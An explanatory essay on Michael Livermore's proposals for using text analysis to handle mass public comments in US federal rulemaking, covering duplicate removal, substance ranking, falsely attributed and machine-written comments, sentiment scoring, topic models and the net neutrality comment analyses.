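# Michael Livermore on text analysis and mass comments in US rulemaking

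## What agencies owe commenters, and the problem Livermore set out to solve

US federal agencies make most of their binding rules, on matters from air pollution to mortgage forms, through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal, anyone may send in comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final rule with its reasons. Most proposals draw few comments, but a handful draw hundreds of thousands or even millions. Scholars and officials have argued for two decades about how agencies should read these comments and whether most of them deserve to be read.

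Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks agencies should use computers to analyse the comments they receive. He was previously the founding executive director of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University think tank that works on the quality of government decisions, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, which interviewed him about the idea. He developed it with Vladimir Eidelman and Brian Grom of FiscalNote, a Washington firm that analyses government data. *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation* (Livermore, Eidelman and Grom, 2018) uses comments that FiscalNote had collected. One of the tools it tests is also FiscalNote's, so Eidelman and Grom were in part evaluating their own company's product. Language models, AI systems that can write, classify and summarise text, have since changed how comments are sent and read.

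### From proposal to courtroom

The procedure is based on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It begins inside the agency, where a team of programme specialists, scientists, lawyers and economists drafts a proposal, as Farina, Newhart and Heidt describe in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2012). Their superiors review the draft. If the rule is significant and comes from an executive agency, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) also reviews it. OIRA is a White House office that checks, among other things, whether the rule fits the President's priorities.

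The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and opens a comment period. The APA entitles "interested persons" to submit "written data, views, or arguments", and in practice anyone may do so. Most people now comment through regulations.gov, a government-wide website that opened in 2003. Comments the agency posts become part of the docket, the rulemaking's public file.

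The statute lets the agency issue the rule after considering "the relevant matter presented". Courts have read more specific duties into those words. An agency need not discuss every fact or opinion in the comments, but it must show a reviewing court that it aired the major issues of policy, and it must answer significant comments. The law professor Nina Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, quotes the test that a federal appeals court set out in 1977. A comment is significant if, assuming it is true, it bears on the agency's decision and adopting it would require a change in the proposed rule. The agency need not answer a speculative comment that gives no factual or policy basis. Agencies usually give their answers in the preamble, the long explanation that accompanies the final rule.

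Opponents of the final rule can sue, and a court can strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule because the agency had not properly addressed commenters' objections. Such a defeat wastes staff time and consultants' fees, but Livermore and colleagues suspect the political damage is greater, because an agency can issue only a few major rules in a presidential term and a failed rule takes the place of another it could have issued.

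These procedural rules affect which comments get attention. If the final rule departs too far from the proposal, the agency must run another round of comment, so agencies tend to settle the large questions before they publish anything. Mendelson also looked for a case in which a court had struck down a rule because the agency ignored commenters' values, and as of 2011 she had found none. An agency therefore takes a much greater legal risk by overlooking an engineer's objection than by overlooking ten thousand expressions of dislike.

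### From 50,000 comments to millions

In 1996 EPA proposed stricter national air quality standards for ozone and particulate matter. The proposal set off congressional hearings and heavy lobbying. EPA opened a telephone line and an e-mail address, then a novelty, to take comments, and received about 50,000. In 2014 it proposed to tighten the standard for ozone alone. Industry again opposed the change, and health and environmental groups again supported it, but this time EPA received more than 430,000 written comments, over eight times as many.

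Livermore and colleagues chose the pair because the rules are so alike. They give two reasons for the growth: the internet made commenting easier, and gridlock in Congress moved large policy fights to the agencies, where advocacy groups followed. Comparing a single pair of rules cannot separate the effects of the two. Later totals were much higher. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 rulemaking on net neutrality, the question of whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike, drew over 20 million comments, as Mendelson notes in *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021), an essay reprinted by the Center for Progressive Reform. Such totals count submissions, not people. Software generates some comments, and some carry the names of people who never sent them.

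The 2018 article contains one slip that makes the change look larger than it was. It gives the number of comments on the Clean Power Plan, EPA's proposal to limit greenhouse gases from power plants, as nearly 20% of the votes cast for the House of Representatives in 2014. The correct figure is about 6%, since EPA received about 4.3 million comments and the article's own footnote gives roughly 75 million votes for major-party candidates.

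Mass commenting is also rare. Farina and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 4,000 proposed rules a year. Only a few of these prompt a mass-comment campaign. Tools for reading comments in bulk would therefore matter for a small number of rules, though these tend to be the most contested.

### What comments are worth, and to whom

Livermore and colleagues sort the benefits of commenting by who receives them. One benefit, output value, is what comments add to the quality of the rule. A study that links a chemical to cancer has output value, and so does a manufacturer's account of how it would comply. They also count political information, such as a warning that a powerful group will fight one provision.

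Input value is what the chance to comment is worth to the people who take part. A parent who writes about an air quality rule because their child has asthma may not change the text but may still care about having had a say. Research from criminal courts to offices suggests that people accept decisions more readily when they feel the decision-maker has listened to them.

Observer value is the benefit to outsiders who learn from the record. A congressional committee may learn from the comments that a rule is in trouble. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec used comments on the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, to compare the financial industry's carefully researched submissions with citizens' short letters.

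A million copies of one form letter may have input value for the million people who sent them but add no more information to the rule than one copy would. Even that input value depends on people believing that somebody listened, which is hard to believe when nobody could have read all the comments.

### Whether a bare preference should count

No scholar in this debate wants agencies to decide rules by counting the comments on each side. Courts have repeatedly held that agencies need not side with the majority of commenters, and the advice on regulations.gov is that commenting is not a vote. In its 2003 rulemaking on media ownership, the Federal Communications Commission received over a million comments, 99.9% of them against its plan to allow more consolidation, and kept to its position. Many commenters and campaigners still believe that the number of comments matters. The scholars disagree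 about how an agency should treat a comment that states a preference but gives no reason that an official could test or answer.

Cynthia Farina of Cornell Law School and her co-authors would give such comments little weight in the drafting of a rule. They classify preferences by the thought behind them. A spontaneous preference is formed with little or no thought. A group-framed preference rests on what an organisation has told people who identify with it. An informed preference is one formed after considering reasonably full facts and the arguments on both sides, and an adaptive preference is an informed one that its holder has adjusted to what seems workable. Elections count all four alike, because voters don't have to explain their choices. A rule gets its legitimacy from the agency's public reasoning. The agency must examine the evidence, consider alternatives and explain why some interests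 give way to others. A preference stated without reasons doesn't help officials do this, even when the question is one of values.

This argument applies well to mass comments, because they nearly always come from campaigns. Campaign e-mails are meant to persuade people and recruit members, and they usually present one side. The people who respond are not a representative sample of the public. The political scientist Stuart Shulman found that more than half the e-mailed comments in two rulemakings, on mercury and on the polar bear, came from people who had each sent at least two form comments, and in some cases more than 300. People's preferences also change when they learn more. In a deliberative poll, where participants receive balanced information before they answer, James Fishkin found that a majority for cutting foreign aid became a majority for raising it once people knew its true share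 of the budget. Farina and colleagues argue that a court would be right to reverse an agency decision based on as little information as a typical form letter contains. They see a place for mass comments among political appointees and at OIRA, where officials will notice a large volume of mail whatever the agency says about it in the preamble.

Mendelson distinguishes technical questions, such as how much reducing arsenic in drinking water would lower cancer rates, from questions of value, such as how much risk people should have to tolerate. Congress often leaves both to the same agency officials, who have no special competence in questions of value. She considers a comment on a specific proposal better evidence of what someone wants from it than a vote for a presidential candidate. In her view, borrowed wording does not make a comment empty, since the sender has usually put a name to it,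 and companies also pay professionals to write theirs. In *Should Mass Comments Count?*, her direct reply to Farina, Mendelson (2012) added that throwing out comments because a group had organised them would probably leave the remainder far less representative.

She asks only that agencies pay special attention when comments are very numerous, lean strongly one way, raise something the statute allows the agency to consider, make a coherent and persuasive case, and point away from the agency's plan. An agency might then commission a poll, hold focus groups or take the issue to its senior officials. She gives examples of agencies that responded to public feeling. In 2000 the Agriculture Department barred irradiation from organic food, and the only reason it gave was consumer preference as shown in the comments. In 1997 the Transportation Department had heard from drivers who wanted switches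 to turn off their airbags, many of them out of largely unfounded fears. It held focus groups, sharply restricted the switches and started a public information campaign. The airbag case answers part of Farina's objection, because the department learned from misinformed commenters what it needed to explain.

Michael Herz of Cardozo School of Law takes a position between the two. His *Data, Views, or Arguments* (2013) examines the three nouns in its title, which come from the APA, to ask what lay people can contribute. As Livermore and colleagues read him, he accepts in theory that even unsophisticated comments may deserve consideration, but sees how hard it is to extract anything useful from them and to decide what it should change. His later essay, *E-Rulemaking's Democratic Transformation*, quotes a comment on the Volcker Rule that consisted only of the word "regulate". Officials need concrete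 examples, data and alternatives that the statute permits, and lay commenters seldom supply them. Herz thinks views matter most earlier, when an agency is choosing which problems to take up. Livermore made a similar point in the University of Virginia School of Law interview. By the time a proposal appears, the agency has usually moved past the question that interests the public, such as whether to regulate greenhouse gases at all, and is working on technical detail.

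Herz (2021), in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, asked what duplicates can add if agencies read comments rather than count them. Mendelson answers that duplicates give agencies a reason to look further. She and Farina are closer than the titles of their articles suggest, since neither would have agencies decide by counting comments. They differ mainly on whether considering a poorly informed preference is worth an official's time, which depends partly on how much time that takes.

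### The haystack and the forest

Livermore and colleagues leave the dispute open and start with the dilemma agencies face. An agency that openly disregarded mass comments would invite a backlash. One that solicits them but gives them little attention may, as Mendelson warns, teach people that taking part is pointless. One response is to help people write better comments. Farina's group at Cornell ran Regulation Room, a website where trained moderators drew useful detail from participants, and 18F, a federal digital team, built a platform that let people attach comments to particular sections of a proposal. The 2018 article is about a complementary approach, extracting more from comments as people already write them.

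Livermore and his coauthors divide that work into two problems. The first is the haystack problem, in which an agency may fail to find and answer a few substantive comments among a very large number of others. Agencies have usually hired contractors to search through the comments. This is expensive, and because experts would cost even more, the readers are often inexperienced and can miss things. Lawyers face a similar task in large lawsuits and already use software to search the other side's documents. Unlike some litigants, though, commenters want the reader to find what they wrote.

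The forest problem arises when an agency considers each comment separately and cannot see patterns across them. Suppose thirty thousand people write in, including shop owners worried about thin profits and parents worried about asthma. No official can read every letter and remember them all. If several readers each summarise a share of the letters and a colleague then summarises those summaries, detail is lost at each step. A concern that is minor in each letter but appears in thousands of them may never reach the person who decides.

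A tool for the haystack problem ranks or filters comments to produce a short list for officials to read in full. Its worst failure is missing a comment that someone later raises in a lawsuit. It puts brief, informal letters at the bottom, but a tool for the forest problem has to keep those letters because it describes the whole collection, such as which subjects recur or how favourable the language is. If that description is distorted, the error is harder to catch than a missed comment because nobody has read everything. Livermore and colleagues tried one tool of each kind on the Clean Power Plan comments.

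The debate over preferences also affects the two problems differently. Farina, Mendelson and Herz all think agencies should find the substantive comments, and the threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to look for them. The forest problem matters most if Mendelson is at least partly right, but it would still matter if she were wrong, because a pattern can also consist of facts, such as a side effect of the rule that hundreds of people mention in passing. Agencies have little incentive to look for either kind of pattern, so Livermore and colleagues turn to the courts and the White House to create that incentive.

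## Sorting the comments: duplicates, false names, machine-written text and substance

### Removing duplicates

EPA posted only 34,388 of the 4.3 million comments it received on the Clean Power Plan, less than 1%. Most of the others were probably copies, since agencies may choose not to post duplicates from mass mailings, according to regulations.gov. Livermore and colleagues use the rule to show how much staff time automated sorting could save. They estimate that an employee who spent ten seconds putting each comment into a rough category would need over ten thousand hours to sort them all.

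The total is about 11,900 hours, or six years of full-time work. At the same speed, the 34,388 posted comments would take about 96 hours, or under two and a half weeks. Removing duplicates therefore accounts for over 99% of the time saved, and EPA had apparently done that before Livermore and colleagues ranked anything. Ranking is still useful because one long comment can occupy lawyers and engineers for days, and a good ranking would help them decide where to start.

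Software finds exact copies easily. Near-copies are harder, because many senders add a line or change a few words, and the agency must decide how much new text deserves a separate reading. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, grouped 42.3 million federal comments from 2016 to 2026 with a method called MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share by comparing a small fingerprint of each. They could link only about 18% of all comments to an agency's response. When they counted groups instead of individual comments, the share was 27% to 87%, depending on the agency, which suggests that much of what agencies leave unanswered is form mail.

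The work of sorting comments is growing. Marcum and Paine report in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that agencies published about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year on regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Agencies did not open more dockets to match, but very large responses have become more common. These figures leave out the copies that agencies do not publish.

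EPA still posts one letter to represent thousands from a mass campaign. Its proposal on which waters federal law protects closed for comment in October 2026 with 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, 47 of them representative letters from mass campaigns. This keeps the docket readable, but outsiders have to trust the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain how easily anyone could inflate it. The comment form asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities they represented, and the site added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants, but its docket holds about 165,000. The General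 Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question in September 2026 but did not correct the old totals.

### Ranking by substance

Even without the duplicates, EPA had to search tens of thousands of comments for the few it would have to answer. Livermore and colleagues ranked them with FiscalNote's gravitas score, which combines signs of sophistication such as a comment's length, number of attachments, how complex or coarse its language is and how many cogent arguments it makes. The score also depends on whether the author is an organisation, a key person or an ordinary individual. Livermore and colleagues list the features but do not give their weights or explain how the software recognises a cogent argument.

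The top-ranked comment, from the environmental organisations Sierra Club and Earthjustice, was 274 pages long, with 73 exhibits and 13 appendices. A comment from Ameren, an energy company with 2.4 million electricity customers, also ranked near the top. The median comment read like a form letter with a personal ending, in which the sender complained of having "been screaming about this for 50 years". The comment at the 20th percentile simply thanked EPA for its courage and foresight.

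The order looks sensible at these points, but an official who stopped after the first few hundred comments would have missed a substantive one in 1,000th place. It came from the West Virginia Community Action Partnership, an association of local groups that serve low-income families. In 1,600 words, the association supported the rule's aim and argued that EPA had no criteria for judging whether a state's plan gave people fair access to clean energy.

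The score also produced one conspicuous mistake, placing a form letter in the top five because its file was so large. Over 30,000 electricity customers in South Carolina had apparently signed copies of the letter, and the sender filed them in bulk as images. The letter asked for "equitable treatment" of nuclear units under construction in the state, a more specific request than most form letters make, so an official might have wanted to see it anyway.

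Livermore and colleagues acknowledge that they had not independently verified that their features indicate substance. Their examples come from selected points in the ranking, so they cannot show how many important comments the score placed too low. An agency could estimate this by reading a random sample of low-ranked comments. If it read 300 and found nothing of substance, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the low-ranked comments were substantive. For the Clean Power Plan, that could still leave more than 300 substantive comments among those ranked low, and an agency can lose a lawsuit over a single unanswered objection.

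As a better method, Livermore and colleagues propose training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on comments from past rulemakings. Each comment would be labelled by whether the agency had thought it serious enough to answer or to change the rule for. The classifier would then pick out new comments likely to deserve the same attention, and people would read the rest as they do now. That review limits the risk of missing a serious comment, but it also means the classifier saves little reading.

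The labels are harder to get than the proposal implies. The same article notes that agencies often answer comments without recording which ones they are answering, so Spangher and colleagues had to reconstruct the links with language models. They checked their method on a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) docket in which the agency had taken the unusual step of citing comments by number, and recovered 88% of about 1,200 known links. One of their models matched responses to comments fairly well at agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. It did very badly at six others, including the Food and Drug Administration, for which they had at most 25 confirmed matches to test it on. An agency with few past examples would have the same difficulty.

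A classifier trained this way would also learn from agencies' past mistakes. Good comments that staff overlooked would be labelled unimportant in the training data, although the tool is supposed to find such comments. Agencies' past responses also reflect which commenters could get their attention. In a statement published with ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), Mendelson notes that studies consistently find industry groups have outsized influence in the comment process. (ACUS is the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure.) A program trained on that record could learn to favour comments written in the style of a corporate law firm and pass over a nurse who reports something new in plain words. Hiding commenters' names would only partly help, since length and vocabulary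 also indicate who had professional assistance.

### False names in the net neutrality docket

ACUS published its advice after a study by Steve Balla, Reeve Bull, Bridget Dooling, Emily Hammond, Michael Herz, Michael Livermore and Beth Simone Noveck. They wrote the ACUS report *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) and developed it into an article, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022). They distinguish mass comments from computer-generated comments, whose text comes from software, and from falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who did not send them. For example, identical letters that thousands of real people send under their own names are mass comments but are not falsely attributed.

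All three concerns came up in the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. The FCC received nearly 22 million comments by the deadline and another three million afterwards. Only about 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. The New York Attorney General concluded that 9.3 million comments used false identities, including over seven million from a single submitter.

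In another statement published with the ACUS advice, the law professor Richard Pierce puts the Attorney General's count of fake comments at 18 million, split about equally between the two sides. The difference is accounted for by the fakes opposing the repeal, which number 9.3 million in the Federalist Society summary of the investigation. Most of those came from a 19-year-old college student whose software made up names. On the other side, internet providers had paid consulting firms $8.2 million to generate comments. The Attorney General found no evidence that the companies funding this work knew directly of the fraud.

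Removing duplicates would still have left about 1.3 million comments, six per cent of the 22 million, which would take some 3,700 hours to sort at ten seconds each. Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, said in a statement to ACUS that the volume of comments often stopped the FCC's filing system from working properly and made it almost impossible to search for comments with relevant data.

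Balla and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such comments did not amount to a crisis "at this time". They knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules or to rulemaking in general. This is plausible for an agency that judges arguments on their merits. But their evidence was limited. In the summer and autumn of 2020 they interviewed GSA officials and staff at EPA, the FCC, the Transportation Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a sample they did not intend to be representative. Their report also warns that agencies may struggle to tell computer-generated comments from human ones, and staff could hardly have described the effects of comments they had failed to recognise.

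### What ACUS recommended

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted its nonbinding Recommendation 2021-1 in June 2021. On mass comments, ACUS asks the General Services Administration to give agencies a common tool for finding duplicates and encourages campaigns to file one comment with many signatures. Agencies may post a single example of identical comments but should count every copy in any total they report.

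Agencies should label the computer-generated comments they can identify or store them separately, and agencies with their own comment sites should consider testing whether the submitter is human. People who find their names on comments they did not send should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous. ACUS would still let an agency rely on the content of such comments, provided the agency says so when it issues the final rule. A sound technical point remains sound whoever sent it, but a false name matters more when the comment depends on personal experience, such as a wheelchair user's account of an inaccessible building.

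ACUS expressly left open how much weight agencies should give to mass comments or to their number. Pierce thought the trouble came from the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote, and that ACUS had avoided addressing it. He predicted that both sides would send even more comments in the next net neutrality rulemaking and that companies with money at stake in other rulemakings would do the same. He wanted ACUS to consider discouraging mass comments altogether. May supported the recommendation as far as it went but asked for another project on curbing mass form comments.

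While ACUS was still drafting, more than 80 organisations and individuals, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood, raised the opposite objection. They warned in a letter that agencies might treat genuine mass comments as a burden and display them in ways that hid how many people had taken part. Free Press, one of the groups behind the letter, acknowledged that the latest draft tried to separate real comments from fake ones. The final text partly meets the objection by requiring full totals and stating that widespread participation is not a problem in itself, although the totals were less reassuring while anyone could add 999,999 to them.

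### Comments written by language models

Balla and colleagues did their interviews two years before ChatGPT appeared. Form letters then shared wording, so software could group them. People can now use a language model to word the same demand in thousands of ways. If all 4.3 million comments on the Clean Power Plan had been worded differently, removing duplicates would have saved almost no time, and the rough sorting would have taken the full 11,900 hours.

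The best-documented suspected case comes from southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air regulator, voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 e-mails opposing the plan, while most of its agenda items draw fewer than half a dozen comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the e-mails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing custom letters instead of repetitive ones.

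The headline is more definite than the evidence. The reporters could not establish how the campaign used AI. The regulator's cybersecurity team wrote to a small number of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The denials are also evidence only about false names, and do not show who or what wrote the text. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people from its database.

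It is also uncertain whether the e-mails decided the vote. People inside the agency thought the e-mails almost certainly influenced it. But the consultant who ran the campaign counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups that also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

California Environmental Voters, a group that supported the southern California rules and wants a criminal investigation, points to similar accusations in North Carolina, where local officials said constituents had denied sending CiviClick messages about gas projects. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the company gave the money to a group accused of using AI to oppose a rule phasing out gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these cases was a federal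 rulemaking. The southern California board includes elected politicians who vote on proposals, and they have more reason to respond to the number of comments than a federal agency that must defend its reasoning in court.

Detection is difficult because automated submission and machine-written text have to be detected separately. A test for human users, such as reCAPTCHA, can stop a program from submitting comments, but it cannot detect text that a person has pasted in from a chatbot. It is also unclear whether such text should count against the sender. ACUS defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substantive content comes from software. If a shop owner tells a chatbot what worries her about a rule and sends the letter it produces, the views in it are still hers by Mendelson's reasoning about form letters and hired lawyers. An agency can check whether people agreed to the messages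 sent in their names by contacting a random sample of senders, as the California regulator tried to do on a small scale. This works however the text was written, but only if enough of them reply.

Spangher and colleagues asked language models how proposed rules should change, without giving them points to make, and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched something a person had said. The feedback was more general, with fewer citations and less personal experience than the real comments. For most models, it agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions, in some cases on as little as 26% of the unions' claims. Telling a model to adopt a persona did not remove the skew.

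If many people let a model decide what to say, a docket could grow without gaining much information, and some groups' concerns could become harder to notice. The experiment is less informative about campaigns, which would tell the model what to argue, or about individuals who supply their own facts. An agency also cannot use vagueness to identify machine-written text, because many people write vague comments too.

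Language models also make the gravitas score less reliable. Length, vocabulary and attachments used to be reasonable signs that somebody had spent time or money on a comment. A campaign can now produce them with little of either, and officials would have to check the contents of each long submission before they could safely set it aside. Grouping comments by meaning instead of wording would reduce the reading, because officials could read one full statement of each argument. But it would also group people who had reached the same view independently, so it could not show whether a campaign had organized the comments.

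ACUS has reopened the subject, advertising in April 2026 for consultants on a project about processing public comments (Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update*, 2026) and asking the public in October for information on how agencies do this work. H.R. 9643, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would provide for guidance on labelling mass comments and for policies on computer-generated ones. To label mass comments, an agency would have to recognise a campaign even when its letters share no wording.

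## Reading the comments as a whole: sentiment, topics and summaries

Once the comments are sorted, officials can read the long technical ones in full, but tens of thousands of short letters may remain. The forest problem is working out what those letters have in common. Livermore and colleagues tried two methods, sentiment analysis and topic models, both based on word counts. Language models can now do much of this analysis and also write summaries, but they make different mistakes.

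### Scoring the tone of a comment

Sentiment analysis uses word choice to estimate how positive or negative a text is. It requires a lexicon, a list of words marked as positive ("wonderful") or negative ("terrible"). Researchers can build one by adding synonyms to a few obvious words, or by comparing the words used in high-rated and low-rated product reviews. Livermore and colleagues describe a comment's score as the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative words.

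One supporter of the Clean Power Plan told EPA, "It would be a complete disgrace if this plan was not enacted." If the lexicon marks "disgrace" as negative and the other eleven words as neutral, the comment scores 0/12 − 1/12, or about −8%. Another person, apparently an opponent, wrote "support american energy and not the marxist agenda". If "support" is the only marked word, that comment scores 1/8 − 0/8, or +12.5%. An agency that treated these scores as positions on the plan would get both people's positions wrong. Software often drops common words such as "it" and "the" before counting, which would move both scores further from zero but leave their signs the same.

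The errors arise because the score doesn't account for what each word refers to. People who want a pollution rule often write about illness, greed and delay, so their comments can score as negative even though they support the rule. More complex software tries to match each positive or negative word to its target, such as one provision of the rule. Livermore and colleagues suggest that agencies could use this software to see which provisions people dislike, but their own study used the simpler method.

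### Agency politics and the tone of comments

The study compared agencies. Livermore and colleagues expected agencies whose staff hold more extreme political views, in either direction, to propose rules that more commenters dislike, and so to receive more negative comments. They scored nearly three million comments from the first seven years of the Obama administration, covering 1,445 rules with at least 100 comments each, and averaged the scores for each rule.

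Livermore and colleagues measured ideology using a 2007–2008 survey of more than 7,000 senior federal officials, about a third of whom replied. The survey asked officials how they would have voted on 14 questions that Congress had decided in 2006, including a rise in the minimum wage. Livermore and colleagues used only the answers of career officials, who tend to stay when the presidency changes hands, and calculated how far each agency stood from the average agency. They had both rules and ideology scores for 18 agencies.

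More moderate agencies received more positive comments. The regression, controlling for the year and the number of comments, gave a coefficient of −0.03 on an agency's distance from the average. The most extreme agencies were about 0.5 from the average, so the model predicts that the net share of positive words in their comments would be 1.5 percentage points lower (0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015) than in comments to the most moderate agencies. In a 200-word letter, that is a difference of three words.

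The model explained only 2% of the variation between rules. When Livermore and colleagues replaced each rule's score with its agency's average, the figure rose to 21%. Averaging removes the large differences among an agency's own rules, so the higher figure does not mean that ideology predicts the response to any particular rule. In the model, 30,000 additional comments were also associated with the same 1.5-point rise in tone, possibly because large campaigns choose more positive wording.

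The result was statistically significant at the 1% level, but that probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The calculation treats each rule as a separate observation, but ideology scores vary only between agencies, and the 18 agencies have only 16 distinct scores. Rules from one agency may draw comments of similar tone for reasons unrelated to ideology, such as the industries it regulates. Researchers usually allow for this by clustering, which treats rules from the same agency as related evidence, but Livermore and colleagues report no such adjustment. The result did hold when they added indicators for EPA and seven other agencies one at a time, so a single agency is unlikely to have produced it.

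Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause. Livermore and colleagues point out that an unpopular mission could both attract angry comments and discourage moderates from working at the agency. People also choose whether to comment, so commenters' tone may differ from the public's. And an agency that posts every copy of an angry form letter will appear to have angrier commenters than one that posts a single copy.

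Livermore and colleagues also warn against treating negative comments as a sign of bad work. If organised interests write most of the comments, a rule that protects the public may draw hostile ones. The study shows that software can find a weak pattern in a very large collection of comments, which is useful to political scientists, but an official who wants to know what people think of one rule would learn little from its average score.

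### Finding subjects with a topic model

A topic model looks for recurring subjects. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words, so that every word in the vocabulary has some probability of appearing under every topic. The probability of a word in a given document is then:

p(word | document) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | document)

The sum runs over all the topics. Suppose a model of air pollution comments has two topics, health and cost. The word "asthma" makes up 5% of the words in the health topic and 0.1% of those in the cost topic. If a parent's letter is 70% health and 30% cost, the expected share of "asthma" in the letter is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0353, or about 3.5%. If a shop owner's letter is 10% health and 90% cost, the expected share is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0059, or about 0.6%.

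In practice the calculation runs in the other direction, from the words in each document to the topics. The analyst chooses the number of topics, typically between 10 and 100, and the software searches for the topics and mixtures that best account for the words. It produces lists of words, which a person has to interpret. In a well-known model of 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, one list included "stars", "astronomers", "universe" and "galaxies", which made its topic easy to name. The lists are often less clear for public comments, where most people use the same few words.

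Livermore and colleagues fitted a twenty-topic model to the comments EPA had posted on the Clean Power Plan. Words such as "carbon", "clean" and "energy" appeared in many topics, so the researchers looked at the words that distinguished each topic. One topic contained legal terms from the Clean Air Act, such as "stationary source" and "electric utility". Another combined "carbon tax" with "fee", "dividend" and "citizen", the vocabulary of people who want to tax carbon and return the money to the public. Others consisted largely of the names and web addresses of the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund, which had organised letters.

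Two topics dealt with nuclear power. One included the words "waste", "reactor" and "radioactive", and the other included "construct", "credit" and "baseline". The first looks like a debate about safety. The second may concern how much credit states should get for nuclear plants, the kind of issue raised in the South Carolina form letter about units under construction. A search for "nuclear" would have mixed the two. But the word lists do not show which side people took, so officials would have to read some of the comments to find out.

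Livermore and colleagues say the model gives sophisticated and simple comments the same weight. This is true in that it uses no measure of quality, but it estimates topics from words, and a 274-page submission contains as many words as a thousand or more short letters. A few long comments could therefore have helped to produce the topic of legal terms. The article also does not report what share of the collection each topic accounted for, which an official would need to know before calling a concern widespread.

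A simpler alternative is to search for lists of words chosen in advance. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) uses this method to compare the arguments of individuals and organised groups in energy and environmental rulemakings. Holm and Goodwin published their keyword lists, so readers can check what they counted. But a keyword search finds only the subjects the analyst already had in mind, while a topic model might reveal a side effect of the rule that nobody at the agency had considered.

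### How analysts' choices changed the net neutrality results

In 2014, three years before it proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, the FCC asked for comments on what those rules should be. The Sunlight Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigned for open government, analysed the first round of comments, and so did Quid, a data analysis firm working for the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism.

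Sunlight Foundation's *What can we learn from 800,000 public comments* (2014) grouped 800,959 comments with a topic model. About two-thirds objected to letting companies pay for faster delivery of their traffic. At least 60% were form letters, and fewer than 1% clearly opposed net neutrality. But about 5% carried messages against regulation, so the figure for opposition depended on how clearly a comment had to express it. Sunlight published its code, its data and an interactive map that let readers open the comments behind each topic.

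Quid drew its map from a sample of 250,000 comments, according to Public Knowledge, an internet policy group. Every theme on the map favoured net neutrality, although some comments opposed it, as KCUR (2014) reported. Quid had merged the copies of each template into a single point, KPBS (2014) explained, and the opposing comments in the sample all came from form letters. The opposition therefore almost disappeared from the map. Merging copies makes sense for an agency looking for distinct arguments, but the map would have misled a reader who took it for a picture of public opinion.

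Livermore and colleagues criticise how Quid labelled its themes. Sunlight listed the words its model had found, but Quid used labels such as "ISPs already have monopolistic power", which reads like a conclusion about internet service providers. The full study, Knight Foundation's *The Future of the Open Internet* (2014), was meant to help policymakers and citizens understand the debate. Livermore and colleagues found its method unclear, and its PDF gave readers no way to find the comments behind a theme.

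In the second round, by contrast, 60% of about 1.6 million comments opposed net neutrality, according to Sunlight Foundation's *One group dominates the second round of net neutrality comments* (2014). Sunlight attributed 56.5% of all the comments to one conservative group, American Commitment, which had used at least 30 versions of its letter. About 4% of the remaining 728,000 comments were opposed. The analysts also read 1,844 comments, mostly not form letters, and found 1,575 in favour of net neutrality, nine opposed and 260 unclear.

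Someone could therefore report the opposition as 60%, 4% or 0.5% without inventing a number. The 4% figure is the hardest to defend as a neutral measure, because it leaves out one side's largest campaign and keeps the other side's. Three-quarters of the remaining comments were also form letters. The 60% figure was based on incomplete data, as the FCC later acknowledged. The FCC said it had released about 2.5 million comments, but Sunlight could find only 1.67 million in the files. Sunlight Foundation's *Clearing up the confusion about Sunlight's analysis of network neutrality comments* (2014) reports that groups that favoured net neutrality said they had sent far more comments than the files contained.

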